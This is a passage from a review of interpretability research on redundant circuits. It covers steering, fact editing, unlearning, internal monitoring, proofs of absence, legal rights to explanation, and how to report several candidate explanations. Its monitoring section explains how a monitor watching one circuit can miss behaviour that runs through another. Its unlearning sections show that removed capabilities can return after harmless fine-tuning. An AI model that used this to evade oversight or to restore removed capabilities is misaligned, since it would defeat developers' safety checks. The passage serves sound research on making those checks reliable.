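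Wang and Veitch (2025) found something similar in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, when they tried to make a language model more truthful. They edited Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. They began with an existing method that trains a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones, selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and pushes their activations towards the average for true answers. This worked much better than doing the same to 16 random heads, which often had no noticeable effect. The difference could be taken as evidence that the model represents truthfulness in the selected heads.

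But the comparison was unfair to the random heads, because the method calculates the push from the same activations as the probes, so a head with a poor probe may also get a poor push. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each location by training the edit to make true answers more likely and false ones less likely. The trained edit did about as well at the 16 selected heads as editing all the heads, and it often did equally well at 16 random heads. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that matched the edit to all the heads, though none of the five had an accurate probe.

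A developer could therefore use any of the five heads for steering, but successful steering doesn't prove where a behaviour is located. The edits were trained on examples of true answers, so they may have supplied something that the heads lacked, like forcing E to contribute. The experiment covers one concept in one fairly old model, so it is unclear how often random heads would work elsewhere.

Effective edits can still differ in their side effects. If A also contributes to some other behaviour and B doesn't, switching on B is safer. A developer has to compare the options to choose well, but there doesn't have to be only one option. Steering a model away from a behaviour is harder. When all four components are on, switching off A leaves a total of 4, and the behaviour continues.

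### Editing a fact

Model editing permanently changes a network's weights, for example to make it output "Sweden" as the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid. Some influential editing methods were based on the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, had learned.

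They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of denoising. In one example, the prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the model's representation of the Space Needle lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the lost probability comes back:

tracing effect = (probability after restoring − probability with noise) / (original probability − probability with noise)

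If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.462, their tracing effect would be 0.461/0.922 = 0.5.

Hase and colleagues edited the facts with ROME, which changes one weight matrix in one MLP block. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing shows where to edit, facts with a stronger tracing effect in a layer should be easier to overwrite there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 in layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

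Part of the reason is that ROME works in almost any layer. Its average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact without replacing it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

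Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers. They also conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions, so tracing may correctly locate the information without helping anyone choose where to edit. In the four-component network, a developer could make E contribute −5, which lowers the total from 6 to 1 and stops the behaviour without changing A, B, C or D. Tracing the behaviour to those four components would be correct, but the developer wouldn't need that result to make the edit.

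Later work is divided. *SoK* (2025), a survey of methods for making language models forget, describes controlled experiments in which changing random regions worked as well as changing those chosen by localisation methods. *LACUNA* (2026) also cites evidence that the success of editing and unlearning is not causally linked to targeting the parameters these methods select. But *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) notes that applications to factual knowledge commonly report much better results for located parameters than for random ones.

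Wang and Veitch's experiment suggests one way to reconcile these results. The heads they had selected stood out under a crude edit but not under the best available one. Studies with weaker edits may similarly find an advantage that stronger edits would eliminate.

It is also hard to check whether a localisation method is right. As *LACUNA* points out, there is usually no independent record of which parameters hold a piece of knowledge, and comparing one method's results with another's shows only whether the two agree. *LACUNA* therefore provides a testbed in which researchers know where the knowledge is.

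Further training can change even a correctly located circuit. According to *Navigating by Old Maps*, circuits for skills that depend mainly on attention heads change drastically, while those for facts, which depend mostly on MLP blocks, are much more stable. A developer who found the only circuit for a skill before fine-tuning might have to find it again afterwards.

### Removing a capability

To remove a capability, a developer has to disable at least one member of every sufficient set. In the four-component network, that means disabling A, B and either C or D. Removal therefore requires knowing all three sufficient sets, but it doesn't depend on there being a unique circuit.

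Stopping the behaviour is easier than making sure that it doesn't come back:

| Intervention | New total | Smallest change that restores the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Make E contribute −5 | 1 | E weakens from −5 to −4 |
| Remove A, B and C | 1 | D strengthens from 1 to 2 |
| Remove A, B, C and D | 0 | Other components contribute 2 |

All three interventions would pass a test that looks only at the output, although the first leaves every original component intact.

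Researchers study this problem as unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) applied three unlearning methods to TOFU, a benchmark built from facts about invented authors. With enough training, the models stopped producing the target keywords, but fine-tuning them on harmless text brought the keywords back.

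Text with a similar sentence structure to the forgotten material did more to restore it than text on the same topic. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, which trains a model away from the unwanted text, fine-tuning on the same topic restored nothing, while text with a similar structure needed only a few updates. SCRUB suppressed the keywords soonest but was much more vulnerable than the other two methods, and the keywords returned completely. So fast and complete suppression is weak evidence that the removal will last.

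Fine-tuning may restore what a model forgot even when the training material has no obvious connection to it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied networks that had learned to recognise clauses in logical formulas. After researchers erased one clause, training on unrelated clauses could restore it. The paper offers two possible reasons. Erasure may change the weights so little that almost any further change can undo it, as when E weakens slightly. Or the erased clause may share features with other clauses, so that training on those rebuilds the shared features. For example, if A also serves a behaviour that the developer wants to keep, further training on that behaviour may bring A back.

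*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that unlearning in language models mostly changes the dominant components of the model's internal representations, roughly the directions in which activations vary most, and that relearning tends to reverse those changes first. The paper proposes concentrating the changes in minor components, where they are harder to reverse. This might make unlearning last longer even if nobody has a complete list of circuits.

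Models that have forgotten the same data can differ internally in ways that matter later. Unlearned models are usually compared with a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) tested models along a straight line between the weights of a retrained model and those of an unlearned one. Earlier work had found that two models share mechanisms if performance stays steady along such a line. For most unlearning methods, the measures of forgetting did not change smoothly along the line, even when the models at both ends were about equally useful. The unlearned models apparently used different mechanisms from the retrained ones to produce similar behaviour.

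*Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) found a similar pattern in image classifiers. Methods with similar scores on standard tests could leave very different features in the network. The mismatch between these features and those of the retrained model predicted how the network would behave when researchers partly retrained it on the forgotten images. This is some of the best evidence that it matters which mechanism produces a behaviour, because explanations that fit the current outputs equally well can imply different behaviour after more training. In this case, however, the mechanisms were in different networks.

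The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists as a recurring finding that unlearning that appears successful can fail recovery tests. But the methods tested on TOFU are defined by what they train a model to do, not by where they change it, so their failures don't show that disabling every located route would fail too. A direct test would locate as many routes as possible, disable them all, and then try to restore the capability. For comparison, researchers would also try to restore it after changing an equal number of random parameters instead.

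Knowing where knowledge is stored may be only part of the problem. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats evidence about storage location as only one consideration in choosing which parameters to change, and examines whether that choice should change during unlearning. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. With all three algorithms, models with less entangled representations lost less of what they were supposed to keep. If B also supports a useful ability, a developer can learn from a complete list of sufficient sets that removing B will harm that ability, but the list won't prevent the harm.

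### Monitoring

An internal monitor reads a model's activations to detect unwanted behaviour, ideally before it has any effect. If two circuits, A and B, can each produce the behaviour, a monitor that watches only A will work well on inputs that activate A but miss the behaviour on new inputs that activate only B.

Watching A, B and C would solve this problem, because every sufficient set contains at least one of them. But it would also cause false alarms, since C contributes only 1 and may be active when the behaviour doesn't occur. Watching the total would avoid both errors, and the developer wouldn't need to know about any of the circuits.

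So a monitor should, if possible, read a point that all the mechanisms pass through. In a language model, though, such a point may be close to the output, where the monitor may have little advantage over reading the text.

Wang and Veitch doubt that localisation helps with monitoring, because changes in unrelated parts of a model can also alter its behaviour. In their experiment, a monitor on the 16 heads with the best probes might have missed an edit to another head that changed an answer. But they did not test a monitor, and their edits were artificial, so a model in ordinary use may never change its answers this way.

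The argument that monitors can miss alternative mechanisms is clear, but there is little direct evidence of how often they do. One reason for caution is that Sutter and colleagues' most complex alignment maps did badly on names absent from their training data. A better test would use a model known to have two mechanisms, such as the small transformers that Makou and colleagues trained either to copy a word or to recall it from a memorised table. Researchers could train a monitor on copying prompts to predict the model's answer from its activations, then see whether it still works when the model answers from memory.

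If further training changes attention circuits as much as *Navigating by Old Maps* reports, developers would also have to recheck any monitor that relies on those circuits after each update to the model.

### Showing that a capability is absent

To show that a network lacks a capability, a researcher has to rule out every route to it. The four-component network has only 16 on–off settings, so a researcher can check them all. In a language model, a researcher can only search for routes and report finding none.

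*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search of this kind, but its purpose was to find backup circuits, not to prove that a capability was missing. The paper traces how models represent animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. In each of four models, the researchers took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85, deleted its edges and repeated the search on what was left. They used EAP-IG, a refinement of the gradient-based EAP method. The new circuits had almost no faithfulness in any model.

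The paper takes this as evidence that its circuits are not arbitrary choices among many equivalent ones, but acknowledges that a backup might need a different objective, different data or a much larger set of edges.

Deleting a circuit and searching again can also miss alternatives. In the four-component network, a search that first returned {A} would then find {B}, and then {C, D}. But if it first returned {A, B, C}, deleting that set would leave only D, and the second search would find nothing. The researcher might then conclude that there was one mechanism, even though A and B are each sufficient. A failed second search shows at most that no good alternative lies wholly outside the deleted circuit.

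Deleting a circuit and searching again would also miss alternatives that share a few essential edges with it. Chen and colleagues' circuits A and B in GPT-2 small had little overlap, but the network needed both, so this method could find one and miss the other.

A claim of absence also has to specify what people might do to the model. The models tested on TOFU had stopped producing the keywords, but produced them again after a little fine-tuning. Someone who offers a model only through a website might care mainly about what it can currently do, but someone who publishes the weights has to consider what it could do after further training, which they can't determine by searching its current circuits.

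### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation when an AI system contributes to a decision about them. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those that assess people's credit. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

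The right's starting date is less clear. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, but it did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date remained 2 August 2026, so on paper the right already applies.

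But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when those rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. The text doesn't settle how these changes affect Article 86. A deployer could argue that it owes nobody an Article 86 explanation before December 2027, and perhaps not afterwards if its system was already on the market by then. A claimant could reply that legislators chose which parts of the Act to postpone and didn't include Article 86.

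An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires explanations of some automated decisions. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, describes a case in which an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used and how. The explanation has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", and handing over an algorithm is not enough. It could be appropriate to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result.

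Neither law requires an explanation to name an internal location. A diagram of attention heads would probably fail for the same reason as an algorithm, because most people couldn't understand it or use it to challenge the decision. In its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, a European federation of consumer groups, expects the court's interpretation to guide Article 86 as well. BEUC wants explanations to cover the system's purpose, the data it used and how it reached the outcome, so that people can recognise a violation of their rights, but it does not ask for explanations to identify circuits.

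Redundancy can still make a legal explanation misleading. Suppose a lender refuses a loan to any applicant with at least 2 risk points. A low income adds 2 points, a past default 2, a short time in the current job 1 and a recent change of address 1. An applicant with all four problems has 6 points. The lender could truthfully say that the low income was enough for a refusal, but if the applicant got a better-paid job and applied again, they would still be refused, with 4 points.

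A useful explanation has to include every reason that would keep the decision the same. Internal redundancy matters only if it affects those reasons. If two components both respond to low income, the applicant doesn't need to know which one the lender's engineers found.

Interpretability might help to check a deployer's claims about its model. The court's phrase "actually applied" implies that a plausible explanation isn't enough. If a lender claims that its model ignores nationality, a researcher could look for mechanisms that use it. But the claim is that no mechanism uses nationality, so finding one circuit that doesn't would prove very little.

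### When explanation methods disagree

Explanations of automated decisions often come from methods that score each input by its influence on the result. For the refused applicant, three reasonable ways of scoring give three different answers:

| How to score a factor | Low income | Past default | Short time in job | Change of address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it alone from the application | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
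| Add it alone to an application with no problems | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over every order of adding factors | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The last row shows how often each factor tips the decision when the four factors are added one at a time, in each of the 24 possible orders. Low income tips it when it comes first, or second after one of the two minor factors, which happens in 10 of the 24 orders. The fraction of orders in which a factor tips the decision is called its Shapley value, and the popular method SHAP is based on it.

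All three rows are correct, but an applicant could draw different conclusions from them. The applicant might take the first to mean that nothing mattered, and the second to mean that the minor factors were irrelevant, although together those factors were enough for a refusal. The scores conflict because each method measures something different about the same rule.

Studies reported in *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) have also found that SHAP and LIME, two common methods for scoring inputs, rarely agree. Schuster and Boge argue that people should trust an explanation only if different methods with the same goal produce it. The methods should also give different explanations for different models or decisions, since methods that agree about everything may do so for the wrong reasons.

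Schuster and Boge add that each method should pass a similar test on its own before anyone compares it with others. Some popular methods fail, such as saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image influenced a classifier. These maps can look very similar for trained and untrained networks, and in one case two very different predictions had nearly the same map.

Agreement is a reasonable safeguard, but it can't replace checking against a known correct explanation. Schuster and Boge accept that consistent explanations may still be wrong, and that researchers have yet to measure how well consistency predicts correctness. The condition that methods must share a goal also matters, because without it the three rows above would count against one another, even though they all follow from the lender's rule.

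When methods conflict, a deployer free to choose between them can report the reason that is easiest to defend. The applicant can't tell from a single set of scores that another method would have given different scores. Schuster and Boge's paper is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often deployers take advantage of this or how applicants respond.

| Use | What it needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Steering towards a behaviour | Any effective set | Five of 24 random heads matched an edit to all heads (Wang and Veitch) |
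| Editing a fact | Any place where the edit works | Tracing barely predicted where edits succeed (Hase and colleagues); later results conflict |
| Removing a capability | Every sufficient set blocked, and kept blocked | Harmless fine-tuning restored forgotten text (*Rethinking Benign Relearning*); the benefit of targeting located parameters is disputed |
| Monitoring | A signal present whichever mechanism is active | Little direct evidence |
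| Showing absence | Every route ruled out | One method found no strong compact backup in four models (*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*) |
| Explaining a decision | All the reasons that affect the outcome, but no internal location | The GDPR requires the principles "actually applied" (Court of Justice) |

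## Can the candidates be narrowed down, and what should be reported if they cannot?

Sometimes several explanations pass only because a researcher has asked too few questions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes mathematically when asking more questions helps. It defines an explanation's risk, L(e), as its average error over the chosen questions. The task is identifiable if only one admissible explanation has the lowest risk.

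### Asking more questions

The paper works through a very small network whose input X is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The network copies X into two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1, so either copy is enough by itself. The candidate circuits are {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty circuit. To run a circuit, a researcher sets the nodes outside it to 0.

Suppose we score a circuit only on whether it gives the network's output for a given X, which is the ordinary test of faithfulness. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} always give the right answer, so they tie with a risk of 0. The empty circuit always outputs 0 and has a risk of p.

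The tie breaks when the researcher also asks what would happen if A or B were held at a fixed value. If B is held at 1, the network always outputs 1. The circuit {A} has no B to hold, so it still outputs X, which is wrong when X is 0. The table gives the probability of a wrong answer when p is ½ and all five questions are equally likely:

| Question | {A} | {B} | {A, B} | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
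| No intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Hold A at 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Hold A at 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Hold B at 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Hold B at 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Risk | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |

Only {A, B} is right every time. Holding A at 1 is an interchange intervention, since it gives A the value it takes on a different input. Such interventions can therefore distinguish between equally faithful circuits.

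Adding questions can rule out explanations but cannot admit new ones, because any explanation that answers the longer list exactly also answers the original questions exactly. If several explanations fit, dropping questions therefore cannot leave only one.

This guarantee applies only to exact answers, and small circuits in language models are rarely exact. Suppose two circuits have errors of 0.1 and 0.2 on one question. If their errors on a second question are 0.2 and 0.1, both average 0.15, so adding the second question has turned a clear winner into a tie. Reporting the error on each question makes this visible.

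Here, preferring the simplest explanation discards {A, B}, the only circuit that answers all five questions, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. Swapping A and B doesn't change the network, so no preference that treats the two nodes alike can choose between them. The same preference for simplicity does break some ties, such as the one between {A} and {C, D} in the four-component network. But in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, many incompatible circuits remained even among the smallest faithful ones.

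A researcher can also force a unique answer by restricting which explanations are allowed. If the only options are {A} and the empty circuit, the answer is {A}. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts such restrictions as long as researchers report them, so that readers don't mistake an assumption for a finding.

In practice, it is hard to know which questions to add. The right interventions are obvious in the two-copy network, but redundant pathways in a large network may matter only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish them.

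### Swapping a circuit and its surroundings

"Which Circuit is it?", a series of blog posts from 2026, tried increasingly strict tests on a small network trained to compute XOR. Two candidate circuits, numbered 34 and 44, gave the right outputs, and neither noisy nor unusual inputs showed which was better. In the third post, *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, the researchers changed the values of individual neurons. Circuit 34 predicted the network's response slightly better when they changed neurons inside the circuit and kept to normal values. Extreme values were less useful. Nearly every candidate passed when the researchers set neurons inside the circuit to extreme values, probably because the neurons' outputs level off at high values. Both leading candidates failed when the extreme values were outside the circuit, so the neurons they left out still mattered.

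*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the fourth post, treats each circuit as one unit and the rest of the network as its surroundings. The researchers ran the network on a "clean" and a "corrupted" input, then transplanted values from one run into the other:

| Score | Transplant | Good result for the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Clean circuit into corrupted run | The clean output returns |
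| Necessity | Corrupted circuit into clean run | The clean output disappears |
| Completeness | Clean surroundings into corrupted run | The clean output does not return |
| Independence | Corrupted surroundings into clean run | The clean output remains |

The sufficiency and independence tests both combine a clean circuit with corrupted surroundings. They can give different results because a transplant fixes only the transplanted values, and the network recomputes the others. In the independence test, corrupted neurons outside the circuit can therefore disturb later neurons inside it. This can't happen in the sufficiency test, which fixes the circuit's own values.

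Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only circuit 34 had the top scores for completeness and independence, which test the network outside the circuit. This is a reason to be wary of studies that test only what a circuit can do by itself.

"Completeness" is a weaker requirement in the post than in Wang and colleagues' work. In the four-component network, {A, B, C} would pass the post's test, because D contributes only 1 and can't restore the behaviour. The same circuit fails Wang and colleagues' test, which also removes parts of the circuit.

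Different ways of connecting the neurons in number 34 remained tied on all four scores. This was probably unavoidable, because the tests swap the values of neurons while the full network runs with all its connections. The result therefore depends on which neurons a circuit contains, not on how it connects them. Interventions on single connections, which the ACDC search method already uses, might break the tie. The post instead suggests studying the network's weights. The post's success with the neurons is encouraging, but it comes from one tiny network and four inputs.

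### Combining several kinds of evidence

A circuit can also fail because no sensible account of what its parts do would make it work. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, recommend explaining a behaviour at four levels and using each to constrain the others. Their example is recalling a fact, such as the capital of France:

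- The computational level specifies the task: given a subject ("France") and a relation ("capital"), return the missing item ("Paris").
- The algorithm breaks the task into steps. One candidate raises the scores of everything associated with France, does the same for capitals, combines the scores and returns the highest.
- The primitives are the basic operations that carry out these steps, such as a memory that detects a pattern and returns information stored with it.
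- The implementation identifies the parts of the network that perform those operations, perhaps MLP blocks.

A list of edges covers only the last level. Vilas and colleagues suggest that such gaps may explain why locating a fact in a network didn't help researchers edit it, since they had found a relevant part without working out what it did.

They also call for severe tests, which an explanation would probably fail if it were wrong. Researchers should check that a rival mechanism or an untrained model would not produce the same result. Chen and colleagues found a three-edge circuit in GPT-2 small that seems to complete names by counting them, and this explanation could be tested in this way. In "Jason and Dustin found a necklace. Jason smiled. Dustin gave it to", both names occur twice. A mechanism that only counts names should give them equal probability, so if the full model gave "Jason"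 a much higher probability, counting could not be the whole explanation.

Finally, Vilas and colleagues want researchers to check whether an explanation still holds for other kinds of facts, other training runs and larger models. These checks are sensible, but the paper only proposes them and doesn't show that they lead to a single explanation. They couldn't distinguish {A} from {B} in the two-copy network, because those circuits differ only in location. Severe tests are better for eliminating wrong explanations than for choosing between two that are both partly right.

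### Training networks with fewer connections

Another approach is to train networks that allow fewer alternative explanations. Penalties that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with uniqueness in small Boolean networks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) imposed much stronger sparsity. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which discourages the model from using more neurons for a concept than it needs.

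For 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part was held at its average value. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same overall training loss. The circuit for one task, closing a string of text with the right kind of quotation mark, has 12 nodes and nine edges. Each node is a single neuron or channel instead of a whole attention head. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

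Deleting the circuits' few nodes severely harmed performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. This rules out a good alternative that lies entirely outside the circuit, but not one that shares some of its nodes. Some redundancy also remained after sparse training. Gao and colleagues removed apparently redundant parts by hand from a circuit that tracks how deeply a list is nested, then rescaled the rest. They considered this redundancy harmless, but warned that merging nodes can hide cases where several concepts share the same neurons.

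The best evidence for the nesting circuit is a successful prediction of the model's mistakes. The circuit averages a signal over all the preceding text, so the signal should weaken as a list gets longer. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the full model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistakes. An explanation that didn't involve averaging would have given no reason to expect them, so the experiment comes close to the severe tests that Vilas and colleagues want.

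Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and they doubt that sparse models will ever reach the frontier. At a fixed size, making a model sparser simplifies its circuits but makes it less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights it is hard to keep the circuits interpretable. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists scale and computation as the main obstacles.

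*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extended the approach from circuits to single weights. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger share than in dense models. But a weight, like a neuron, may have a clear role and still be one of several that do the same job.

To study models that already exist, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. This preliminary result shows that the translated change can steer the dense model. It is weaker evidence that the dense model uses the same circuit, because edits to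 randomly chosen attention heads can also steer a model.

### Making a less detailed claim

When explanations disagree about details, a researcher can report what they have in common. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (ICLR 2026), Sun and Toneva suggest comparing whole families of implementations. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Researchers can then ask whether two models run the same algorithm before knowing what that algorithm is.

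Their method first creates variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then measures how well a linear map can convert one model's internal representations into another's. If the two models run different algorithms, each should resemble its own variants more than it resembles the other model. If they run the same algorithm, its own variants should be closer only about half the time. Let f be the share of comparisons in which a model's own variant is closer. The score is then:

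congruity = 1 − |2f − 1|

It is 1 when f is ½, and 0 when a model's own variant is always closer.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on transformers they had built by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The transformers used six solutions, four that sorted the list and two that counted its entries, with 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between models that used the same solution. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group but only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected broader similarities between algorithms.

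They then applied it to the name-completion task. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models shared one circuit and Pythia models another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. This fits the earlier findings, although two Pythia models resembled particular GPT-2 models more than expected. The families also differ in design and training data, so their representations might differ even if their algorithms did not. A useful control would be a task that both families are known to solve in the same way.

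The method also requires researchers to choose a circuit. To create variants of GPT-2 small, they have to decide which components are irrelevant to completing names. If the published circuit leaves out part of what the model uses, altering the components outside it may change the algorithm.

A less detailed claim also conveys less. Sun and Toneva measure how much the implementations of an interpretation can differ, which they call interpretive compression. A complete list of a network's weights has only one implementation, whereas every network that gets XOR right implements "it computes XOR". Claiming only that the network computes XOR would end the dispute over whether a neuron carries Q or R, but would not explain how the network computes its answer.

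A better level of description removes arbitrary differences and keeps the rest. For example, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. Sparse autoencoders are separately trained networks that re-express a model's activations as features. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, each corresponding to a direction in activation space. The researchers counted a feature as reappearing if another autoencoder had one pointing in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

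On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many reappeared almost every time, while a smaller group almost never did. But the unstable features spanned similar subspaces from run to run. This is possible because different sets of directions can span the same subspace. For example, distances north and east can describe any position on a map, and so can distances north-east and north-west.

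The subspaces must overlap somewhat, because the unstable features spanned roughly three fifths of the dimensions, and two subspaces that large must share at least a fifth. But Gerasimov and colleagues have stronger evidence. They trained a classifier to recognise unstable features by their direction in one run, and it worked almost as well on other runs. They also found that removing stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

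In this case, a researcher could report the stable features individually and the unstable ones as a subspace. Hu and colleagues recommend looking for whatever stays the same when the components change, and cite this result as an example. This approach works well when the candidates are different descriptions of one computation. But if a network has two parallel mechanisms, looking only for what they share could leave both out.

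### Reporting a core

When a circuit search is repeated, most edges appear in only some of the searches, but others appear in nearly all of them. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of image models, reports that 34.5% of edges appeared in at least 90% of repeated searches, and that larger datasets made circuits more stable. Makou and colleagues found a similar split in their copying circuits. When they drew new words, the edges shared by all word-frequency bands usually reappeared, whereas edges specific to one band appeared in only one or two of three draws.

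*CIRCUS* (2026) bases its reporting on this pattern. It runs a search under 25 configurations and reports the edges found in all of them as a core and the rest as alternatives. In one example, the core contained 625 edges, or 2.5% of the total, and scored 0.78 on the paper's measure of how much of the model's influence on the output a circuit covers. Adding another 35,725 edges raised the score to 0.96, so a reader can see how much coverage is lost by reporting only the core.

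Edges found in all 25 configurations had, on average, about 70 times as much influence as edges found in only one. But an edge's stability correlated only weakly (0.29) with how much its removal mattered. The alternatives outside the core accounted for 45% of the total influence, so the core is not the whole explanation.

A core can be badly misleading when a network has parallel mechanisms. The smallest sufficient circuits in the four-component network are {A}, {B} and {C, D}, which have no component in common, so their core is empty. Someone who reported only the core would conclude that the search had found nothing reliable, although all three circuits work.

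### Uncertainty or several mechanisms?

Before reporting several circuits, a researcher should check whether they differ because of noise in the search. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) identifies sources of noise that would affect any search for a small circuit. Such a search has to score components on individual inputs, average the scores over a limited sample and apply a cutoff. The scores vary from input to input even when researchers calculate them exactly.

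A better search can remove some of this variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces CEAP, a method that found more consistent circuits than the widely used EAP-IG when researchers drew new sentences from the same source. The two methods' circuits were about equally faithful, so CEAP didn't gain consistency by choosing irrelevant edges. But sentences with different templates activated distinct circuits, and the paper recommends searching for those separately. If a researcher mixed the templates, some of the variation would reflect real differences in what the model does.

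*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating an analysis with new samples and settings, then publishing a confidence set, meaning all the explanations that remain plausible. A Bayesian version gives each explanation a probability. Suppose a researcher initially assigns a probability of one third to each of {A}, {B} and {A, B} in the two-copy network. Running the network normally never changes these probabilities, because all three circuits predict the same outputs. If the researcher holds B at 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, which eliminates {A}. Holding A at 1 instead eliminates {B}.

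Before those interventions, readers could easily take the probabilities to mean that the network uses either A or B and the researcher doesn't know which, when in fact it uses both. "We don't know which of these is right" and "both of these work" are different findings, and readers can't tell from a list of circuits which one the researcher means. For circuits A and B in GPT-2 small, the first would be closer to the evidence, since the network could not do the task after losing either one.

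The list should also come with the test each circuit had to pass. Chen and colleagues define strong non-uniqueness as the existence of two circuits that overlap little and are both faithful within a tolerance ε on a given set of prompts. Anyone who reports such a pair should state ε, the prompts and what replaced the missing edges, because changing these can change which circuits pass. For GPT-2 small, a helpful report would include all 20 circuits from the repeated search, the 11 edges they share, what happens when those edges are removed, and the settings used.

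### What do papers disclose?

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that researchers should also state their assumptions. A high faithfulness score shows what happened during an intervention, but to conclude that a circuit is *the* cause of a behaviour, a researcher has to assume, among other things, that the circuit contains every pathway and that the intervention didn't activate a dormant one.

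Economists routinely state such assumptions when they make causal claims, and Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same. They propose five requirements:

- The abstract says whether the paper makes a causal claim.
- If it does, the abstract names the strategy that supports the claim.
- The main text has a numbered list of assumptions, with reasons to believe them.
- For each core assumption, the researchers test it, show how the conclusion depends on it or say what would count against it.
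- The paper explains how its conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

To show that the problem is widespread, Lin and Liu first examined ten papers and found that none had a section on these assumptions. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without discussing what else the claim required, and three did so in part. The other two did not, and both were about the failures of such methods.

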